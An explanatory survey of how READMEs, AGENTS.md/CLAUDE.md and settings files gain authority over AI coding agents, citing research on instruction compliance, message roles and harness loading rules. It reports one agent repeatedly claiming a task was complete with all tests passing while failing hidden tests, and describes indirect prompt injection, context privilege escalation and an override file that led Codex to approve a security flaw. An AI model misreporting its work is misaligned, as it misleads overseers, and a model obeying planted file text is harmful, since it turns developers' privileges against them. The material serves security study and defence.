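# Project files as instructions: how READMEs, settings and documentation gain authority over AI coding agents

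## What changes when an AI agent reads a project's files?

An AI coding agent is a program that carries out a developer's tasks by reading and editing a software project's files and running commands on the developer's computer. People wrote many of those files, such as project introductions, contributor guides and editor settings, for other people or for simple tools like text editors. When an agent reads one of these files, a sentence in it can change which commands the agent runs. The project's owners often want this, but it can also happen when nobody intended it, or when a stranger added the sentence to cause it.

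Most projects keep their files in a repository, a folder with a history of changes recorded by a program such as Git. Cloning a repository means copying it and its history to one's own computer. A repository's maintainers decide what goes into it. Outsiders can propose edits by sending a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. Public projects take changes from people the maintainers have never met, so their files may contain text by many different people. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) considers three people who could plant text for an agent to find: a malicious maintainer, a contributor who sends a pull request, and an attacker who has compromised a dependency (an outside package the project relies on).

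### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as such a model running in a loop towards a goal, with tools that let it act on its surroundings. The software around the model is the harness, and one trip round the loop goes roughly like this:

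1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at this step. At first that is mainly the developer's request and some standing instructions.
2. The model produces a response, which may contain a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command.
3. The harness asks the developer for permission if its rules require that, and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

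The loop stops when the model produces a closing message with no tool request in it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the introductory file in most repositories. The model responds with a request to print the README. Codex runs that command, appends the file's text after the user's request, and sends everything back to the model. The text is then included in every later prompt, including those in which the model proposes further commands, until the conversation gets so long that Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version.

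The harm a bad command could do depends on what the agent's tools can access, which is usually whatever the developer can access. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

### Text to learn from and text to obey

In the model's context, the developer's request and the README are both text. Software converts all of it into tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model predicts which token comes next. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's words separate from the command so that the database can never run them.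 A language model has no equivalent way to keep the README's text separate from the developer's request.

A conventional model represents each token *x* by the same list of numbers, E(*x*), whether the token occurs in an instruction or in a document, so it has to infer from the surrounding words which of the two it is reading. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction into the representation. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged and replaces E(*x*) with R·E(*x*) for data tokens, where R is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. In tests of whether models would follow a stray instruction in the instruction part of the input but ignore it in the data part, scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for ordinary versions of the same small open models, with little change in usefulness. On one set of injection tests, the average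 share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

Products in everyday use rely on weaker measures. Harnesses put markers around outside text and label pieces of context with a message role, which indicates how much weight the model should give them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

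Reading a project's files exposes an agent to indirect prompt injection, an attack that Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named in *Not what you've signed up for*. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will later read, and the system carries them out as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text asking the recruiter's AI to approve the application. Greshake and colleagues listed code repositories and documentation files among the possible carriers when AI coding tools still mostly completed lines of code.

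Better separation would not be enough for project files, though, because the rotation method works only if the software knows beforehand which text is data. An email program can treat every email as data, but installing software from a README means running the commands in it. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often carry out planted setup steps, and describes this weakness as a structural consequence of designing agents to follow instructions rather than a bug. An agent that never acted on a README would be little use for installation, but one that acts on the whole file will also follow any instructions a stranger has added to it.

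### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the company lost its billing information.

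Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to keep them apart. Such a program is called a confused deputy because someone who lacks its privileges can mislead it into using them. Hardy also looked for the faulty line of code and could not find one. The code had been correct, and "it became wrong when we added home files license". Something similar has happened to READMEs. A line recommending a setup script used to reach only people, who could ignore it. Now it also reaches an agent with a developer's privileges, even if nobody has edited the file.

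The parallel is imperfect because the compiler had a fix that language models may lack. Hardy could repair the compiler with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and permit writing to it, so that it wrote debugging output under the user's authority alone. David C doubts that a language model allows any comparable repair, calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to limit the damage instead. One reason is that the command a model proposes contains only a tool name and some arguments, with no record of whose words prompted it, even though the harness tracks which text came from the user and which from a file.

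### Documentation, instruction files and settings files

Project files affect an agent in different ways. Documentation, such as a README, a contribution guide or comments in source code, has an effect only if the agent opens it and follows it. Day and colleagues express the success rate of an attack that plants an instruction in such a file as R × C, where R is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file and C is the share of those sessions in which it carries out the instruction.

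Instruction files are files written for agents, such as AGENTS.md or Anthropic's CLAUDE.md. The harness loads them without a request from the model, so R is 1 by construction. C is still uncertain. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

Ordinary software processes settings files without involving the model. These files configure an editor, an agent or another tool, and some name commands for the software to run. An attacker doesn't have to persuade the model to run those commands, so a more careful model offers no protection.

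The same file can reach an agent in different ways. If a line in CLAUDE.md imports the README, Claude Code loads both at the start of the session. It asks the developer for approval only if the imported file is outside the working directory. When an agent opens and reads a settings file, that file functions as documentation. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, part of the Visual Studio Code manual, warns that agents could pull any file into the context.

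### Granted authority and influence

A file's granted authority is what someone entitled to decide has allowed it to direct, while its influence is what it actually gets the agent to do. Either can exceed the other. A team may agree on a rule and put it in its instruction file, but the model may fail to apply it because the file has grown too long. That is a nuisance, whereas the security problem arises when a file influences the agent in ways nobody authorized.

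Who is entitled to decide depends on the matter. Maintainers can decide how their project formats its code, but what happens to the passwords on the laptop of someone who cloned it is up to the laptop's owner or an employer. Users also usually give an agent permission without stating its limits. A developer who types "get this project running" has presumably allowed the agent to run the README's installation commands, but she has not allowed it to follow a later line, written in the same helpful tone, that tells it to send her private files to a server. Because she never wrote that limit down, the harness can't check the second command against it. Even without an attacker, an out-of-date README can lead an agent to run a command that the maintainers themselves have abandoned.

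A file also cannot give itself authority. For example, Git has a setting called `safe.directory`, in which users list the repositories they trust. Git's *Documentation* explains that Git must not take this list from the repository being checked, because a hostile repository could then list itself as trusted. Likewise, a sentence in a README declaring the README authoritative does not make it so.

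### One small library, before and after

Suppose a small date-parsing library contains README.md, CONTRIBUTING.md, AGENTS.md and .vscode/tasks.json. A developer who doesn't know its authors clones the library, which also creates a .git/config file, and asks an agent to fix a bug.

Almost nothing changes for `.git/config`. The file holds Git's settings for one copy of a repository, and some of them, such as `core.fsmonitor`, make Git run commands, as GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains. Cloning does not copy this file. Git writes a new one on the developer's machine, so Git's *docs* describe cloning an untrusted repository and looking through its history as generally safe. But in *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, a 2017 discussion among Git developers, one participant worried about repositories that arrive in a zip file or sit on a shared drive with their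 configuration included. A clone can also contain a second repository with its own configuration. Git by default refuses to read the configuration of a repository that belongs to another user, but files from a zip archive normally belong to whoever unpacked them. In these cases, an ordinary Git command can be enough to run the commands in the configuration file. Some developers' shell prompts already run Git automatically, and an agent that runs Git is one more way to trigger those commands.

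The file .vscode/tasks.json lists commands for Visual Studio Code, and everyone who clones the library receives it. The editor can run a task as soon as someone opens the folder, which the trade publication Techzine describes as intended behaviour, not a flaw. As a safeguard, the editor opens new folders in a restricted mode, where tasks do not run until the user marks the folder as trusted. This mechanism works the same way with or without an agent. But according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, restricted mode also disables agents, so a developer who trusts the folder in order to use her agent also allows the folder's tasks to run. The agent can also edit the file. Docker's *Workspace trust* lists tasks.json among the files that an agent can modify even from inside a Docker sandbox, and recommends reviewing such edits like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.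 A misleading line in the README could therefore lead the agent to add a task that the editor runs days later, after the agent has been closed.

Before agents, the instructions in README.md had no effect unless a developer followed them. The developer read the installation section, copied a command or two and skipped the rest. An agent is likely to read the file early. When Day and colleagues asked an agent to explain unfamiliar codebases, it opened the main README in about nine sessions out of ten. An agent can also run the commands it finds there, and the developer may not see them first. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's current starting mode uses an automatic classifier to review most actions and block the risky ones instead of asking the user.

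CONTRIBUTING.md changes in the same way, but agents read it less often. An agent fixing a bug may never open it, while one preparing a pull request has good reason to. Maintainers have real authority over commit messages and tests because they can reject work that ignores the guide, but that authority doesn't extend to anything else on the developer's machine.

The biggest change is to AGENTS.md, which no editor or build tool acts on and people have little reason to open. An agent that supports the file loads its text into the context before the model looks at anything else in the project. The format's website, also called AGENTS.md, describes it as a README for agents and says that they will try to run the test commands listed there. The set of agents that load the file can change without any edit to it. Claude Code used to load only CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic has since made it load AGENTS.md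 in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. A developer who installed that update let whoever writes the date library's AGENTS.md add text to the start of her sessions, probably without noticing that she had made that decision.

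## How common are instructions written for agents, and do agents follow them?

Roughly one in four popular open-source projects now has an instruction file like the date library's AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) reports a census of public GitHub repositories taken on 16 October 2026. It covers repositories that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), had changed in the previous 90 days, and were written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. It leaves out archived projects and forks (copies of other projects). GitHub's search returned 22,854 repositories, and Zarzycki checked the top-level folder of each for a file named exactly AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

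Of these repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had at least one of the two files. The share was 23.2% among projects with 1,000 to 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 projects with more than 100,000. It also varied by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Including other formats, such as Cursor rules and GitHub Copilot's instruction files, raises the overall share only to 29.1%. These figures probably overstate how common such files are in software generally, because the census left out small and dormant projects. The files are also unusually common in projects about language models and agents, which make up 27.9% of adopters and 13.3% of comparable projects without the files.

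In projects that have both files, CLAUDE.md usually just refers the agent to AGENTS.md. Another 2,566 projects have only AGENTS.md. Claude Code's update of 18 September, four weeks before the census, gave the agent new standing instructions in most of those projects.

### What the files contain

Zarzycki used Anthropic's models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify each one. The median project has 818 words of instructions. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and the rest are references such as lists of commands. Most projects have rules about code conventions (74.4%), building and delivering the software (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). About half include an instruction to verify work before declaring it done. By Zarzycki's corrected estimate, about 28% of files mention security.

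Almost three quarters of the directives (74.0%) give no reason. A directive here is any statement with binding force, from a strict requirement to a permission. Most projects give a reason somewhere, but only 10.8% cite an incident or other evidence for a rule. This may be partly because of how the files grow. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners who said they changed their rules mainly to correct an AI system's mistakes, usually by adding another prohibition. A developer who has just seen an agent delete the wrong folder knows why the new rule is there and may not bother to write down the reason. But a later reviewer can't tell whether an unexplained rule came from experience or was slipped in by an outsider, and another one would not stand out among so many.

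The figures on topics are the weakest part of the census. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels. Excluding references, the two sets of labels matched in 82% to 83% of cases on whether a statement was a rule or a description. They matched in only 43% to 50% on its broad subject area. The models' labels matched one another much more closely, but the models all came from one company and may share the same biases. The hand check did not cover reasons, so the 74.0% figure also depends on the models' labels. The adoption figures don't have this problem because they depend only on whether a file exists, but they don't show how many people use an agent that loads it.

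### Who wrote the text

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes that the agent itself can create the first version of an instruction file, so the maintainer who commits the file may not have written it. Claude Code and Codex both have an `/init` command that examines a project and drafts the file. Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of projects' instructions, and 692 projects still had Claude Code's standard opening line word for word. The true share is probably higher, because some other tools leave no recognisable phrase.

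Ordinary development tools also write in these files. In 44 projects, Zarzycki found a block of text inserted by the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites. The block contains a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the issue tracker beads add similar blocks, and 93 projects (1.6%) had at least one block from these tools. Text also spreads between projects, and 3.4% of projects have a paragraph that appears verbatim in the files of at least two other owners. One set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 projects.

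Zarzycki also searched the change history for commits (recorded changes) whose message or author address names a coding agent. Such a commit created 17.7% of the instruction sets with a usable history, and 41.7% had at least one at some point. Counting both these creation commits and the traces in the text, 33.1% of the sets show some sign of a generator, a tool, shared text or an agent's help at the start. This figure could be too high, because some phrases may match by coincidence, or too low, because many agents leave no mark in a commit and some projects forbid them to leave one. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting the AI.

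Most projects maintain their instruction files for agents. Zarzycki found later edits in 81.8% of instruction sets, and sets with a generator's signature were edited about as often as the others. However, someone who corrected one line may not have reviewed the rest.

This complicates the question of granted authority. The Next.js warning is probably useful, and a maintainer who read it before committing it has adopted it as the project's own. But if the maintainer committed it along with forty other changed files, they may not know it exists, even though an agent that loads the file will read the framework developers' text in every session. An agent can also write a rule in one session and receive it as an instruction in the next. Git records who committed the text, which in these cases is poor evidence of where it came from.

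### Whether agents comply

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 public repositories while those files were in force. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that the model classed as explicit, as calling for a concrete action, and as leaving evidence in the changed files. Following a rule about how to name methods leaves such evidence, but running a linter, a program that checks code for style and simple errors, usually does not.

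A second model then wrote ten small checking programs for each instruction and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a program only if it judged at least two pairs correctly and largely agreed with another of the ten programs. This gave them checks for 4,123 instructions. They could test only 2,053 of these, because no commit in the collection touched a relevant type of file for the rest.

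On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they always followed 54.4% of instructions and never followed 37.3%. The small number of relevant commits exaggerates this split, since the median instruction had only three and a quarter of instructions had just one. Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never. Agents complied more often with instructions about implementation details than with those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%).

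The checking programs are a serious weakness. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% correctly tested the instruction. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. A program with that mistake could fail every commit, so agents may have followed some of the instructions in the "never" group. Compliance may also be overstated, because 62.3% of the accepted programs report it when a commit contains nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a floor, but they also concede, rightly it seems, that they can't work out the net effect of these errors. The study also had no comparison without the files, so some of the compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway.

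*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code would follow an instruction to start every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, which no agent would do by accident. Across 1,650 sessions, the agent never wrote the comment when it had no instruction file. With the file, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model added it to between 60% and 68% of functions in the main comparisons. The file clearly caused the behaviour, but the model still left the comment out of about a third of functions, even though the rule was one line long and required no judgement.

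McMillan also tested the usual advice on how to write these files. Compliance did not detectably change when the file grew from 25 to 500 lines, when the rule moved from the top to the middle or bottom, or when other instructions were spread over several files. Even adding a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions did not cancel the rule in this test (compliance was 63.7% without the contradiction and 64.1% with it). The coding task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 complied in 84.4% of functions when it built a button and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, though McMillan noticed that pattern only during the analysis and it varied by task.

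Neither study covers instructions to run commands in much depth, though these matter most on a developer's machine. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) recorded the tools that agents used while solving programming tasks. Agents ran uv, which installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For project-specific tools, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Part of the gap may exist because projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it. But on the same tasks, agents used these tools more with the file than without it, so the mention itself had an effect.

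An agent can't follow a rule it never receives. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) examines the written AI policies of 102 open-source communities. Some are in files that the harness loads automatically, while others are on project websites or in separate repositories, out of the agent's reach. Supplying the rules doesn't guarantee compliance, either. In the 500 tasks of *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), putting a project's contribution policies into the context beforehand raised compliance by 8.75% on average.

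### Whether the files make agents better or cheaper

An agent can follow its instructions and still do no better at its task. Gloaguen and colleagues collected 138 bug fixes and feature requests from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on each task with no instruction file, with the developers' file, and with an agent-generated file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems from GitHub. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance, although the difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was statistically significant.

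Gloaguen and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion in an earlier version of the paper, warning that unnecessary requirements in the files can make tasks harder. McMillan cites the paper as evidence that the files tend to reduce success, but the revised results do not establish a reduction.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect, in 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the project's file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. This is weak evidence on its own, because by Khatri's calculation an experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. Khatri's inspection of the failures is more helpful. In several near misses, the agent had the facts it needed but made a programming mistake. In one, the agent had identified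 from the code which arguments to reject but implemented the check incorrectly, an error that no general guide to the project would have prevented.

A file can do damage when its rules conflict. In October 2026, Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word rules file. One rule told them to do exactly what the task asked. Another told them to add idempotency keys, which the tasks had not asked for. These are identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request so that, for instance, a payment does not go through twice. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on Dhuri's hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but it failed more than half of the hidden ones.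 Dhuri ran each combination only once, and those 11 steps came from four small projects, so the size of the drop is less informative than the fact that capable agents resolved the same conflict differently. A maintainer who agrees with Codex's reading could also fairly object that the hidden tests penalised it for following a rule.

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether these files make agents cheaper to run. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 16.58%. They checked 50 tasks by hand to confirm that the agent had made a serious attempt, but did not test whether the code was correct. Gloaguen and colleagues,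 however, found that generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average, and developers' files by up to 19%.

Khatri suggests that the choice of agent could explain such disagreements, because a task that is easy for one agent may be hard for another. But Khatri mistakenly describes Gloaguen and colleagues' work as a study of Claude agents. They also tested Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the GPT-5.2-Codex model in the Lulla study. Codex's average cost per task in their tests rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files, so a difference between model families can't explain the disagreement.

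Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Lulla and colleagues report time and tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues report money and the number of steps. Charges cover the text a model reads as well as the text it produces. In the Lulla study, the median total of the two was 1.3% higher with the file, even though the agent finished sooner. The average total fell by about 10%, mainly because a few very long runs became shorter. The tasks also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, and only projects whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its conventions. The changes in Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks averaged 119 lines, and one ran to almost 2,000.

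The content of the instructions probably matters at least as much. Gloaguen and colleagues saw agents run more tests and read more files when they had instructions, and that work costs money. Khatri saw the reverse in one project, a compiler called opshin, whose file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks and could be chance, but it would explain the disagreement. If agents mostly follow the file, they will take longer when it calls for thorough testing and less time when it warns that tests are slow.

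### How much control maintainers get

Maintainers can use these files to change how an agent works, but they have little control over whether it succeeds. If a file names the right package installer or test command, the agent will probably use it. General descriptions of a codebase seem to achieve much less. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, they did not help agents find the relevant files any sooner.

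A rule that agents usually follow is a poor safeguard if a single lapse would do serious harm. Sonnet 4.6's record with the `// @tracked` comment would be tolerable for a code style rule but alarming for a ban on deleting customer data. Newer models may do better. McMillan measured 82% compliance for Opus 4.7 in the sessions where it wrote code, although that test used a different version of Claude Code with different settings. Most of the other experiments also used models that have since been replaced. Dhuri's experiments used current models, and one agent still read the file differently from the rest.

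Maintainers of public projects also don't choose which agents their contributors use. In Voria and colleagues' data, Copilot's commits complied with 66.0% of instructions on average and Claude Code's with 52.2%, though the two agents' files may have contained different instructions. A team that tests its instructions on one agent learns little about whether another will follow them. For important requirements, a maintainer would do better to have an automatic check reject changes that violate them, and to use the instruction file to tell the agent about the check.

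## Who decides which files an agent obeys?

Maintainers write a project's instruction file, but they don't decide how much authority it has. Suppose the date library's AGENTS.md tells agents to run `make test` before every commit. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) found that Codex puts such a file in a message with the same rank as the developer's own requests, while OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, puts it in a message that ranks above them. The companies and projects behind the models and harnesses make the choices that lead to this difference, and employers and users can then adjust some of those choices.

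### How model developers rank messages

A harness sends the context to the model as a series of messages, each with a role. OpenAI uses five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages mostly from the person using it. Assistant messages contain the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls, such as the text of a file. According to Li and colleagues, the major AI developers train their models to favour the higher-ranked role when instructions conflict, to make indirect prompt injection harder. A README that an agent opens arrives in a tool message, the lowest rank, so if a planted line in it conflicts with anything the developer typed, the model should follow the developer's instruction.

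Other companies are less explicit. Anthropic's interface has only user and assistant roles, with separate fields for system instructions and tool results. Its documentation gives system instructions precedence over conflicting user instructions and advises programmers to keep untrusted text inside tool results. Google publishes no explicit ranking, though its researchers report that they train Gemini to follow the user's request when a retrieved document contains conflicting instructions. Li and colleagues put all three companies' roles on one scale to compare harnesses, so "system role" means slightly different things for different models.

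OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, are at the top, followed by system, developer and user instructions. The lowest level is guidelines, which are defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. Tool messages, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information unless an instruction that has authority delegates some to them.

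OpenAI has loosened its rules on how files and tool results gain authority over a model. In the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, only "explicit instructions provided in unquoted text" could give them authority, so a developer who wanted an agent to follow the README had to tell it to. The October 2025 version also lets users delegate authority implicitly. If a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, OpenAI expects the model to act on instructions in AGENTS and README files and in relevant code comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as "implicit authority" for some tool outputs and list no further change to it in the August 2026 update.

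In effect, OpenAI decided what millions of users mean when they give an agent a task. It probably guessed right for most of them, since few people want to spell out that the agent may use the project's test command. But the newer rule requires a model to guess what the user would have wanted, whereas it could apply the 2024 rule by checking which message contained the text and whether anyone had told it to follow that text. OpenAI also presents the Spec as a target and acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

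### What twelve harnesses do with project files

The harness sets the role of each message a model receives, so the harness vendor decides which files become system messages, which become user messages, and which reach the model only if it requests them. Vendors rarely document all of this, so Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, and the open-source agents Cline and OpenCode. They did not examine Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

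Li and colleagues call anything that a harness puts into the context a context source, and describe each source by three values:

S = (*s*, ρ, σ)

The content *s* is the text itself. The role ρ is the message role in which the harness delivers it, from system (highest) through user and assistant to tool (lowest). The scope σ is how widely the source applies: to every project this person opens, to one project, or only to the current session. The instruction to run `make test` can have the same content in four places and still differ in the other two values:

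| Where the instruction is | Agent | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library's README.md, which the agent opens | Codex | tool | session |
| The library's AGENTS.md | Codex | user | project |
| The library's AGENTS.md | OpenCode | system | project |
| CLAUDE.md in the developer's home folder | Claude Code | user | every project |

If Codex reads the instruction in the README and copies it into AGENTS.md, the instruction gains the same authority as the developer's own requests and reappears in every later session on that project. No one has to specifically approve this increase in authority. Li and colleagues call this context privilege escalation when an attacker controls the text. This matters because agents often edit these files. In his census, Zarzycki found a coding agent's mark on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that changed instruction files.

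To find the sources, Li and colleagues had a language model read each harness's code and list candidates. Their software then planted a random string in each candidate, started the agent, and checked whether the string appeared in the request to the model, and in which role. It determined each source's scope by launching the agent twice in one project and once in a different folder. Of 463 candidates, they set aside 161, mostly because nobody could put arbitrary text in them, and failed to build a working test for another 20. That left 282 verified sources, from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in the agent OpenClaw. The list is probably incomplete but mostly accurate. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours searching Codex and Gemini CLI by hand, and the automated search had found 66 of the 72 sources they listed, plus one that it wrongly identified as a source.

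Of the 282 sources, 183 (64.9%) entered the system role, 60 the user role, 30 the tool role and 9 the assistant role. These counts don't measure how much of the text a stranger can write reaches the system role, which ranks highest. They treat short and long sources alike, and they include a file twice if the harness looks for it in two places. Many sources are also text that normally only the user writes, such as settings in the home folder, and only 68 are memory or instruction files. Still, if vendors put most stored text in the system role, the model can learn little from the role about who wrote the text or how far to trust it.

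Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code put project instruction files in the user role, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code put them in the system role. Gemini CLI normally also put a project's GEMINI.md in the system role. When the file is in the system role, a model that ranks system messages above user messages should follow the maintainers' file over a contrary request from the developer. A company might want this so that a hurried employee can't override the team's rules, but it makes much less sense when the developer has just cloned a stranger's project.

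Li and colleagues tested whether text in one source could get an agent to add an instruction to another source with a higher role or wider scope. They didn't directly test the conflict described above. In each of 1,761 pairs of sources, they placed an instruction in the lower source telling the agent to write a second, harmless instruction into the higher one. They then deleted the original and restarted the agent with an unrelated task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second instruction reached the model from the higher source in 1,315 pairs, and the agent carried it out in 1,034. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 carried it out in 31 of 51 pairs.

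Li and colleagues regard these as minimum figures because they used one simple template, whereas an expert would tailor the wording. But the instruction only asked for something like printing a greeting, and a model may well be less likely to follow one that asks for private files. The result is better evidence that harnesses let text gain authority than of how often a real attack would succeed.

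### Loading rules that shift authority

A harness also has rules for where it looks for files and when it loads them. These rules are convenient when a project's authors all trust one another, but otherwise they can give a file's authors more influence than anyone intended.

One such rule determines how far an agent looks for instructions above the folder where the developer starts it. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex begins at the project's top folder and works down to the starting folder. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code also stopped at the project's boundary, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it loads CLAUDE.md from every folder above the starting one, up to the root of the file system. A CLAUDE.md left in a downloads folder would then apply to every project unpacked beneath it. Two developers with identical copies of the date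 library could get different instructions because they keep it in different places.

Gemini CLI, in the version that Li and colleagues studied, also searched downwards and loaded every GEMINI.md it found in up to 200 subfolders. This undermines the usual safeguard of a pull request, that an outsider's text has no authority until a maintainer accepts it. A maintainer who asks Gemini CLI to help review a pull request first copies the proposed files to her machine. If one of them is a GEMINI.md several folders deep, Gemini CLI will already have loaded its text into the context when it advises her on whether to accept the pull request.

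Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the agent reads or edits another file in that subfolder. Suppose the date library includes a copy of somebody else's time-zone package, which has its own CLAUDE.md. When the agent reads the package's source code, Claude Code also loads that CLAUDE.md, and a third party's instructions get the rank of a user message. If the agent opened the same CLAUDE.md directly, the text would arrive as a tool result instead. Claude Code also removes certain hidden comments from a CLAUDE.md that it loads automatically, but the model sees them if it opens the file itself.

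Some filenames make the harness ignore other files. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex loads that and skips the AGENTS.md next to it. OpenAI suggests this for teams that need their own rules in part of a large project. Li and colleagues tested this override in a setup where Codex automatically reviewed pull requests, using the maintainers' AGENTS.md as guidance. They submitted a change with a serious security flaw and an override file with instructions to skip the affected folder. Codex approved the change. Without the override file, Codex reported the flaw when given the same code, reviewer's prompt and maintainers' AGENTS.md.

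Users can also suppress a file by accident. Claude Code skips AGENTS.md if there is a CLAUDE.md, and a private notes file called CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. If a project has only AGENTS.md, a developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md stops the agent from reading the maintainers' instructions. Anthropic documents this and offers a setting that loads both, but a developer adding two lines of personal preferences has no particular reason to look it up.

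File size also matters. Codex joins instruction files from the project's top folder downwards and stops adding them when their total size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. OpenAI intends the files closest to the work to override the general ones, but Codex adds the closest files last, so it may leave them out if a long general file uses up the limit.

Agents also receive project text that nobody wrote as instructions. The version of Claude Code in the study collected the five most recent commit messages at startup and put them in the system role. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline put lists of file and folder names in the user role. Contributors write commit messages and choose filenames. In that version of Claude Code, a contributor's commit message outranked the maintainers' CLAUDE.md and anything the developer typed. Anthropic probably didn't mean to give commit authors that authority.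 More likely, a programmer thought recent history would be useful and put it with the other background information.

### Changes since the study

Some of the rules described above may no longer apply. Li and colleagues studied Claude Code 2.1.88 and Codex 0.120.0, and harnesses change from week to week. The researchers reported their findings to all 12 vendors or maintainers, and later versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline are meant to reduce the risks. The paper doesn't identify which behaviours changed.

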